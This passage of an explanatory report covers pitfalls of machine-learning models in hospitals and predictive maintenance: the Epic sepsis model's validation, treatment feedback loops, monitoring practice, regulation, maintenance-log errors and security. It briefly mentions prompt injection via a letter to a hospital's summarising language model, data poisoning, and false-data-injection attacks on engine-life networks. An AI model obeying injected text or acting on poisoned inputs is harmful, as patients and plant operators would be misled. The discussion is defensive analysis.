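Under the amendment, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will also automatically count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness. For machinery, the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

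Whether the water company's pump model counts as high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. The Act covers safety components in the water supply, but the amendment excludes systems that only improve efficiency or performance. If a wrong prediction would endanger people's health, the model is a safety component even if the company bought it to save money on repairs.

Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Articles 10 and 15 for years by not changing its design significantly. If repairing a known weakness required such a change, the repair would bring the system under the Act, which gives the company one more reason to delay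 the repair.

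## Which pitfalls stand out in health care?

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill for treatment, so a model trained on these records also learns the habits of the staff who wrote them. For example, a blood test appears in the record because a doctor was worried enough to order it, and a billing code is there because somebody expected an insurer to pay.

Labels are an especially vulnerable part of health-care data. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose labels were recorded treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Such a model predicts whom doctors treat and repeats their oversights.

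Hospitals also differ from one another and change over time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after its development. In one, the false-alarm rate depended on the scanner's manufacturer. In another, harmful shifts came from new laboratory methods, a different mix of ages, and patients who arrived by a different route. A third found that a model's apparent performance partly reflected which hospital an image came from and how common the disease was there.

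Patient records are private, so outsiders can rarely pool them to study these differences. When four US health systems tested the same sepsis model, each analysed its own patients and shared only the results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

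In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

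Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who prescribe them usually suspect an infection already, so counting later alerts credits the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected. Singh's team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

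Tests of the model's first version at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

Those results no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded. In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

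| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that a hospital using another's setting could miss many cases or get far more alerts than expected. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was rarer there, so false alarms made up a larger share of its alerts than at Emory or in Oregon.

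The last column shows a limit on when the model can help. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The clinical definition may also make the model look better. A case counts as sepsis only if staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which helps turn a flagged patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change and all four systems had already used alerts from the first version. They did not study whether the new model saved lives.

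By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital can therefore keep running a model with known faults for years after a better one is available.

### When treatment erases the evidence

Acting on a model's alerts can also make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 50 of those 80 cases. The record then shows 30 deteriorations among the flagged patients, so the model appears to be 30% precise instead of 80%.

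| Measure | Without the extra treatment | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate (precision) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged (sensitivity) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay stable | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |

The model is the same in both columns, but its record looks worse when the treatment works better. A hospital that judges the model by that record might switch it off.

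Retraining on the record can do more harm, as in the earlier example of the repaired pumps. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) states the problem in causal-inference notation. Let *X* be what the hospital knows about a patient, *Y* the outcome (1 for deterioration, 0 otherwise) and ρ₀ the first model. The first model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the chance of deterioration given the patient's data. Its replacement estimates E[*Y* | *X*, do(ρ₀(*X*))], the same chance when doctors see the first model's score and act on it.

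In the example, the new model learns that patients like those 100 have a 30% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 50%, it will send none for them. The 30% was correct only while the alerts led doctors to treat these patients. Without the alerts, 80 of the next 100 deteriorate, unless doctors notice the danger themselves. A third model trained on those cases would estimate the risk at 80% again, and the cycle could start over.

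A prediction can also make itself come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, a retrained model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if better machines could now save some of them, the hospital couldn't learn this from its own data, because none of these patients get ECMO.

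In this second case, the model looks accurate while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies when this can happen. It also finds that a drop in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping. Hospitals therefore need more than accuracy to judge a model that guides treatment.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back in:

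true precision = precision in the record + (share of all patients whom the alerts saved ÷ share of all patients flagged)

In the example, the alerts saved 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) and the model flagged 10%, so the true precision is 0.30 + (0.05 ÷ 0.10) = 0.80. The correction worked well in simulations, but a real hospital does not know how many patients its alerts saved. It has to estimate the treatment's effect from its records, which may leave out some of the reasons doctors treated one patient and not another. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not suit a model like Epic's that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

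Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a direct answer, but is hard to defend once the alerts are part of normal care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which some wards or hospitals use the model and others do not. Such trials measure whether patients benefit, which matters more than precision. However, they can take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

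### How a Mayo Clinic team monitored a model

Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* how their team at the Mayo Clinic monitored the Control Tower model. The clinic introduced it in 2018 at two hospitals in Minnesota to find inpatients who need palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. The model learned from past palliative care consultations, so it predicts who will get a consultation rather than who needs one.

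Control Tower uses 126 inputs and ran about 80,000 times a day. The team spent six months building a monitoring platform that charted the model's inputs, missing values and predictions. Four people rotated monthly to check the platform every Monday and Thursday, and each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

The team had planned to record whether patients received palliative care, but this required a separate data pipeline, and other work took priority. Without outcome data, the team could only monitor changes in the inputs and predictions. The predictions stayed mostly stable for two years, which suggests that the pipeline was working properly but doesn't rule out concept drift.

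The paper includes a sample of 14 errors from August 2019 to May 2023, which the team collected from old emails. Nearly all were ordinary IT faults. The database that fed the model stopped responding during its nightly update, somebody rebooted a server without telling the team, and a security certificate needed replacing. In November 2022, a change to the structure of a diagnosis code table broke one of the model's queries.

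In one error particular to medicine, the charts showed a gradual fall in blood tests for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the laboratory had started using a new code for it that was not in the training data. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. Retraining would have worked poorly, because the new model would have learned from records in which many troponin results seemed to be missing. The team advises fixing such faults in the data supply before considering retraining, and always retraining if a significant loss of performance persists. It also recommends routine retraining where staff have time, because newer data better reflect current practice.

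Some problems came from limited resources. The team wanted to update a patient's score with every new laboratory result, but this overloaded the computers, so the team switched to updates every four hours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the clinic put some IT staff on leave, and faults that it normally fixed within a day took up to a week to fix.

The team also agreed on what to tell clinicians. A yellow notice meant that scores might be out of date and staff should use their own judgement. A red notice meant that they should not use the tool at all, for instance because an input was missing entirely. These notices are important because clinicians cannot tell from a risk score alone if half the data behind it is missing.

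The account comes from one well-resourced organisation that describes its own work. Smaller hospitals may not have four data scientists to share the job.

### Who should prevent harm?

*Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023) shows how people who build predictive tools see their own responsibility. Researchers interviewed 40 people at 15 US organisations, whom they recruited between July 2019 and July 2020. Most worked for health-care software companies and only five for a hospital. The interviews took place before language models became common in medicine.

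Developers knew about many possible harms. A model could wrongly rate a patient as low-risk, leaving the patient untreated. It could reveal private information, treat some groups unfairly, or send so many alarms that staff ignored them. Some developers worried that doctors would lose skills or that hospitals would waste money on tools that did not help.

Practitioners also said mistakes are easy to make because clinical data come in many formats from separate systems, and developers without medical training may not understand the data. One said it is easy to miss that you have "overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage". Another said the technology industry tolerates failure, but in medicine "you're not allowed to fail with people".

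Developers held widely different views on who should prevent harm. Some tried to make their models easier for colleagues to check, even if the models performed somewhat worse, or worked closely with clinicians throughout a project. Others argued that the benefits justified the risks, or expected clinicians to understand the model and catch its errors. Some saw a role for regulation, although developers generally knew little about the rules that applied to their products.

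The sepsis model shows why clinicians are a weak final safeguard against a model's errors. In the 2021 test, seven of every eight alerts were false, and hospitals had only the developer's own figures until outsiders tested the model. Doctors can overrule a false alert, but they cannot easily notice when the model fails to send one it should have sent. Clinicians may also trust a model too much, and one of the 18 studies in the review by El Arab and colleagues reported a case where this had probably happened.

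### How much evidence comes from live use?

The review started from 628 distinct records and included 18 studies, only a few of which had directly monitored AI in routine care. The others included tests on stored data, work on monitoring methods, interviews about hospital management, and silent trials, in which a model runs on current patients' data but clinicians do not see its output. Most of the evidence came from rich countries, and much of it concerned radiology.

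Silent trials expose a model to live data without putting patients at risk. In one such trial, a model that had done well on past data performed markedly worse. But when another team monitored a model that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures, its performance remained stable even though the clinical setting changed.

Several studies found problems that an overall score had hidden. In one, the model still ranked patients correctly by risk, but the risk percentages it predicted had become wrong. If every predicted risk is twice the true one, the AUC does not change, but a hospital that treats everyone above 20% will treat many people whose true risk is just above 10%.

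*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researcher's team, reviewed 25 earlier reviews and found that they consistently called for monitoring but contained few examples of it in practice. One of them collected 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI, and only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three discussed how to monitor whether a model treats groups fairly, and only one described doing so in practice.

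Hospitals may do more monitoring than they publish, and the review of 18 studies did not systematically search regulators' databases, suppliers' documents or hospitals' own reports. The two reviews also share several authors and some source material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, also concludes that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

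### Privacy, intrusions and manipulated inputs

A model that needs many details about each patient creates a privacy risk even if the hospital removes names. An unusual combination of age, diagnosis and admission dates may fit only one person in a town. One of the 40 interviewed developers pointed out that the risk of identifying someone grows with the amount of data. Hospitals therefore have to weigh the benefits of sharing data for outside tests against the risk of revealing patients' identities.

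Intruders can also disable a model without attacking it directly. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked computers in many English hospitals, which had to cancel appointments. Control Tower could not produce current scores when a routine database update ran late, so ransomware that locked the same database could stop it for days. Hospitals need backups and staff who know how to work without the model.

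An intruder who changes laboratory results could do subtler damage, because both the model and the doctors would rely on false data. Protecting the records requires ordinary security, which many hospitals seem to neglect when they introduce AI. A review of hospital AI platforms cited by El Arab and colleagues rated security and legal compliance as the least mature of five layers, behind data, algorithms and applications.

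Evidence that manipulated inputs can fool a medical model comes mainly from experiments. In the 274 studies that Balendran and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested such attacks only on deep learning models (large neural networks), and about 90% of these tests used images. One study altered clinical notes, for example by replacing words. The review counts what researchers chose to study, so it does not show how often attacks happen.

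The failures in the 18 studies of AI after development had causes such as scanners, new laboratory methods, changes in the patient population and poor fit with clinicians' work, none of which involves an attacker. But those studies did not check for attacks, and hospitals rarely check whether someone has tampered with a scan. An attacker with access to a hospital's systems would also have easier options, such as editing the diagnosis. Language models that summarise records may change this, because an attacker could send the hospital a letter containing a prompt injection.

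### What regulators expect

Regulators want developers to keep checking their models but largely let them choose how. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, published in January 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor European authorities specify how to detect when a model's performance declines. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices will not apply until August 2028, but EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products.

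Updates pose a problem for rules written for finished products. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for authorisation, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it must document each one.

*SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan in which the developer reviews the model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition changes by more than 10%. These triggers are clear, but successful treatment could set off both. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, the alerts halved the number of deteriorations. A trigger should therefore start an investigation rather than automatic retraining.

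Only about 9% of FDA-approved AI tools for health care came with a plan for monitoring after release, according to a finding cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review. Approval documents also often omit basic facts. In an analysis of 692 of them cited by El Arab and colleagues, 82% did not give patients' ages and fewer than 4% reported race or ethnicity. Without these details, a hospital cannot tell from the document whether a model was tested on patients like its own. Many predictive tools do not count as medical devices and never go through FDA review.

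A regulator could also set conditions for a particular use and loosen them in stages. For example, it might let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The early stages should catch common mistakes. If the system makes a serious error with one patient in 20, the first 100 patients will almost certainly include at least one such error. If the rate is one in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that the first 500 patients will include none. That leaves the weekly sample to catch rare errors and later drift, which may be acceptable for acne creams but would be a much weaker safeguard for drugs that can kill.

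## Which pitfalls stand out in predictive maintenance, and how do the sectors differ?

Predictive maintenance means forecasting equipment failure from sensor readings and service records, so crews can repair a machine shortly before it would break. The water company's pump model is an example. Without forecasts, a company either waits for breakdowns or replaces parts on a fixed schedule, often months before they would wear out.

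### Too few failures to learn from

A factory can collect billions of sensor readings but record only a handful of failures. The most useful data follow a machine from healthy running to breakdown. These run-to-failure data are scarce because companies usually repair equipment before it fails, according to the review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026). Researchers often have to use simulation benches or a few public datasets instead.

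Preventive repair keeps a company from seeing when a part would have failed, much as successful treatment keeps a hospital from seeing how a patient would have fared without it. If a crew replaces a working bearing after 18 months, the company knows that it could last at least that long, but not whether it had two weeks or two years left. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can use "at least 18 months" directly. However, standard methods assume that crews did not choose bearings because they seemed close to failure. If crews replaced the noisiest ones first, the model will overestimate how long noisy bearings last.

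*A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) explains that training a separate model for each piece of equipment is often unrealistic, because each may have few failures to learn from. Companies can pool data from many machines, but the machines may differ. They can also use transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from other equipment. Transfer learning helps if the machines fail in similar ways, which is hard to check for a new machine that has never failed.

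Rare failures also make tests unreliable. If a model catches four of five failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes an even smaller test, in which researchers judged how well a model avoided false alarms on a single turbine with one documented fault.

### What maintenance logs get wrong

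Engineers usually take their labels from maintenance logs, which technicians write to organise repairs, not to train models. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) examined 16,316 records from 280 wind turbines, covering about nine years. One record described new brake pads, but its action field was empty. Another gave the action only as "repair" and named no system, although the notes described removing corrosion from pipes near the gearbox.

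Malyi and colleagues selected work logged as corrective or predictive, but the technicians' notes showed that some of it was routine servicing, inspections, resets or upgrades. A model trained to predict work labelled corrective would partly learn to predict when the company upgrades its turbines.

The researchers used a language model to correct and complete the records. It produced failure labels that met their acceptance rules for 71.5% of the records. They checked 800 records against the original notes and approved about 95% of the system codes but only 78% of the failure types. The check could not reveal mistakes in the notes themselves.

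Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, list six common errors from the logs of a real vehicle fleet:

- the wrong kind of vehicle identifier
- vehicles that do not belong to the fleet
- misspelled or non-standard entries
- missing values
- tests of the monitoring system, logged as maintenance
- wrong end dates for repairs

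Wrong breakdown dates are especially harmful because the dates determine which readings count as warning signs. Suppose a pump breaks down on Friday but a clerk enters Monday as the date. The weekend's readings, all zero because the pump had stopped, are then labeled "about to fail", and the model learns to treat zero readings as a sign of coming failure.

Dimidov and colleagues also cite an earlier study of repair logs for hospital sterilisers, in which some records described preventive work instead of failures. If the water company serviced all its pumps every January and counted that work as failures, its model might wrongly link cold weather to breakdowns.

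One precaution when labelling failures is to require agreement between sources. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) covers 72 machines in nine factories of one organisation. The researchers counted an event as a failure only if at least two of three sources supported it: operators' logs, fault codes from the machine's controller and maintenance records. Experts decided unclear cases, but the researchers did not measure how well the experts agreed.

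### When the sensor or the load changes

Sensor readings can change even when the machine has not. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) distinguishes two causes. In sensor drift, the sensor's properties change, so it responds differently to the same conditions. In environmental drift, something other than the measured quantity affects the sensor, for example when heat alters a vibration reading.

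Replacing a worn sensor can cause a false alarm. Suppose a pump vibrates at 5 millimetres per second, the alarm threshold is 4.8, and the old sensor reads 10% low, at 4.5. When a technician fits an accurate sensor, the reading jumps to 5 and the alarm goes off, although the pump hasn't changed. Engineers can recognise this as a false alarm only if someone recorded the replacement.

Such records can also mislead a model that treats every replacement as a machine fault. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) shows that condition-monitoring records mention new cables and sensors as well as new bearings. Abnormal readings before a cable replacement may come from a broken cable on a healthy machine. An engineer who filters out extreme values to remove these readings could also delete those from failing bearings, as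 in the earlier outlier example.

The same sensor trend can also have different meanings under different operating conditions, as *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) points out. For example, a pump might normally vibrate at 2 millimetres per second at half load and 5 at full load. A reading of 4 would then be worrying at half load but not at full load, and a model that does not receive the load cannot tell the two cases apart. Similarly, a model trained only on data from a mild winter may mistake the effects of the first heatwave for faults across the city.

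### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, of which five will fail this month. Its model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines:

correct alarms = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false alarms = 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50

That makes about 54 alarms, of which only about 8% are right. The model is 95% accurate overall, but a model that never warns anyone is 99.5% accurate, because it is wrong only about the five machines that fail. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between the two.

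Whether an 8% success rate is acceptable depends on what the company does with an alarm. Suppose an inspection costs €200, an early repair €2,000 and a breakdown €20,000. Inspecting all 54 flagged machines and repairing only those about to fail costs about €20,000 and prevents €90,000 in breakdown costs. Repairing all 54 without inspecting them costs about €108,000, more than the breakdowns would have.

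Poland and colleagues report a much higher figure. Their model was right 82% of the time when it predicted a fault within 30 days, and it caught 80% of the cases in which a fault followed. But about 27% of their test cases preceded a fault, compared with 0.5% of the machines in the example. They started a new 30-day window every hour, so one fault could account for 720 positive cases.

The paper's figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 7% of the other cases. At the same rates, only about 6% of the alarms in the 1,000-machine example would be correct. The true false-alarm rate may be higher, because the reported catch rate and share of correct alarms imply an accuracy of about 90%, but the paper reports 82%.

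None of the 15 test machines were in the training data, so the test avoided the common pitfall of neighbouring readings leaking between the two sets, which happened at the carmaker. However, the training machines came from the same group of factories, so the result does not show how the model would perform at a new site.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a project at a German carmaker where false alarms were the chief problem. The study drew on company documents and four interviews, with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. Each warning required an on-site inspection, so operators collected warnings and decided which were urgent. The warnings came from rules based on staff experience, so the false alarms are not evidence of a problem specific to ML. The company hoped ML would replace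 writing rules by hand.

Herrmann also studied a pump manufacturer that monitors its customers' pumps with both fixed rules and ML. Technicians and data analysts investigate unusual readings together. Once they understand a problem the model has flagged, they add a rule to detect it. Rules are easier to explain to customers, and the model remains useful for detecting new problems.

### What manufacturing practitioners report

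May, Cassel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 26 practitioners, mostly in one European country, for *Adopting Artificial-Intelligence Systems in Manufacturing*. Thirteen described a system that predicts failures, and 17 had at least six years' experience. In May 2024, the researchers used email, LinkedIn and their own contacts to send out a questionnaire of 11 questions that took 10 to 15 minutes.

About three quarters of respondents named data preparation among the hardest phases of a project. About two thirds named deployment, and similar numbers named operation and managing organisational change. Only ten named testing, and six named implementation. In their own words, 12 respondents described problems with data quality, and 12 described customising and configuring a system. Three said that common challenges could hardly be solved at present and that experience was key, and one added that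 some luck was also needed.

Of the 13 respondents with failure-prediction systems, eight agreed that the system had been worth the money and five were neutral. Among the other 13 respondents, 11 agreed. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the value of predictive maintenance may also be hard to prove, because accounts include the cost of inspections but not the breakdowns they prevent.

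The survey had no question about security, and none of the eight categories of challenge identified in the answers concerned it. May and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit badly configured systems, but this is their own argument, not a survey finding.

Faubel and Schmid (2024), in *MLOps*, describe in more detail how three large European companies deploy models and keep them running. Between August 2022 and February 2023, they held a joint interview of about two hours at each company, with five or six employees in total (the paper gives both numbers). The companies had experienced teams, and company contacts suggested whom to interview, so less advanced companies may have more trouble.

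Only one of the three companies described a predictive maintenance scenario. It builds industrial devices and control systems, and has to adapt its solutions because data differ between customers and sites. Its product owner spoke of "creeping problems" as a plant ages. For example, a valve that once let through half the flow when half open may no longer do so. The model's predictions then get worse, and engineers can't easily tell whether the fault is in the model or the data.

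Operators also make physical changes to a plant that leave the old model unsuitable. Faubel and Schmid warn that automatic retraining can then be problematic without human involvement. For example, a bypass that an operator opens for a two-day repair would distort the retraining in the same way as the contractor's temporary switch to inches.

Automated retraining was still at an early stage in the three companies. A data scientist at one of them, which makes digital technology for industry, said that monitoring was "at a very basic level" and that triggers for retraining were not well developed. Tools have improved since those interviews, but even a better tool cannot detect an open bypass unless someone records it or a sensor measures it.

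### Security in factories and waterworks

Factories and waterworks depend on operational technology, the devices and computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of it is old, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight other US and foreign agencies, notes that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power. To use a model, a company may therefore have to connect this equipment to a central database or a supplier's cloud service, and an intruder could use that connection too.

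CISA recommends that the control network send data out to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. If the water company does this, an intruder who takes over the pump model can hide a failing pump from the planner but can't use the model to switch pumps off. The central database still needs protection, because detailed operating data can help an attacker plan physical damage.

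Companies need to look closely at suppliers because some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may require an internet connection. In voluntary guidance, CISA advises companies to ask whether a product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, whether the supplier will train models on the company's data, and whether operators can turn the AI features off. CISA also recommends having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

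In CISA's hypothetical assessment of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator, one of the safety and security requirements is that false alarms be rare. CISA also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, as in the 1,000-machine example. Too many alarms distract operators and can lead to further human errors.

*Securing the ML Lifecycle* (Kempka and Schaad, 2022), an earlier article in the Industry IoT Consortium's journal, uses two invented cases, a factory and a hospital, to follow security through the lifecycle. The factory trains a model to recognise machine parts from pictures that several dozen suppliers provide, so a mistake or a manipulated picture from any of them could end up in the training data. The hospital sends medical images to a commercial provider's cloud, where the provider retrains its model.

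Kempka and Schaad recommend checking the same four things in both cases: the training data, the training settings, the finished model, and the questions users send it with the answers they get. Their checklist starts with questions any company should be able to answer, such as where the data come from and where the model runs. It then moves to more advanced ones, such as whether the company can prove where the data come from and whether an attacker could poison them. The article gives their own views, and one of them works for Wibu-Systems, which sells software protection.

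False sensor readings could mislead a maintenance model without any change to the model. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) trained three kinds of neural network on a public NASA dataset to predict how much longer jet engines would last. They then falsified sensor readings, continuously in one attack and temporarily in another. Changing the readings from just a few sensors strongly distorted the predictions of all three networks.

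*DODEM* (2023), a paper on defences against such attacks, warns that wrong predictions could leave failures undetected. Both papers study what attackers could do, so they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a real plant this way. A real attack might also go unrecognised, because a false "healthy" reading looks much like one from a worn sensor.

Managers at the German carmaker worried that employees, without falsifying anything, would adjust the warning thresholds to give themselves less maintenance work. Herrmann reports this only as a concern. To prevent it, the managers considered letting only a few selected users change the system, but plant operators objected that these users might know too little about the machines. Logging every threshold change would make misuse easier to spot while still letting operators use their knowledge.

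### How health care and predictive maintenance differ

Herrmann also describes a follow-up study that compared factory interviews at the carmaker with published research on AI for medical images. It found that many of the same management tasks matter in both fields, such as preparing staff for the system's mistakes and controlling changes to the model. However, it did not ask practitioners in both sectors the same questions.

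The comparison below also draws on separate studies, so some apparent differences may reflect what researchers asked. In the last column, "practitioners" means people in both sectors described their side of the difference, "records" means researchers found the difference in data or documents, and "inferred" means it follows from how the systems work.

| Aspect | Health care | Predictive maintenance | Basis |
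|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Patient records and scans from separate systems | Machine sensors and service logs | Practitioners |
| Labels | Diagnoses, billing codes or treatment decisions | Fault codes and repairs, some of them preventive | Records |
| Cause of drift | New laboratory codes or methods, changing patients | Ageing parts, changes by operators | Practitioners |
| Cost of a false alarm | Staff check a patient needlessly and may start to ignore alerts | Operators inspect a machine needlessly and may lose trust | Practitioners |
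| Cost of a missed case | A patient goes without treatment | Production stops, or people get hurt if the machine is critical to safety | Partly inferred |
| Likely attacker | Extortionist or data thief | Extortionist, intruder using a supplier's access, or insider | Inferred |
| Regulation | Medical device law covers some tools, but many never go through FDA review | The EU AI Act will cover safety components, but not tools that only improve efficiency | Laws and guidance |
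| Rolling back | Staff can return to an older model or their own judgement, but cannot undo harm to a patient | Crews can return to an older model or fixed schedules, and can often replace a damaged part | Inferred |

The most useful difference for testing a model is that engineers can experiment on machines. They can run a cheap pump on a test bench until it breaks, or inspect bearings that crews have removed. A hospital can't withhold treatment to check its model's prediction. The advantage shrinks for expensive equipment, since few companies would destroy a turbine to get one more failure record.

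False alarms have a similar cause in both sectors, but machine failures can be much rarer than the conditions hospitals look for. Sepsis occurred in nearly 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan test, and failure in 0.5% of the machines in the maintenance example. The maintenance model's alarms are therefore right less often than the sepsis model's (8% compared with 12%), even though it misses a smaller share of real cases and wrongly flags a smaller share of the rest.

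Some faults are almost identical in the two sectors. If a technician at the water company installs a new sensor under a new name, the pump model stops receiving its readings, just as the Mayo Clinic's model stopped receiving troponin results when the laboratory changed the test's code. Both problems have the same remedy.

The consequences of failure can vary more within a sector than between sectors. A pump that supplies a hospital requires more caution than one that waters a golf course, and a model that recommends intensive care requires more caution than one that predicts missed appointments. Some equipment belongs to both sectors. If a hospital's steriliser fails without warning, surgeons may have to postpone operations. A model meant to prevent such failures would have to learn from the same kind of incomplete repair logs as one for trucks or wind turbines.
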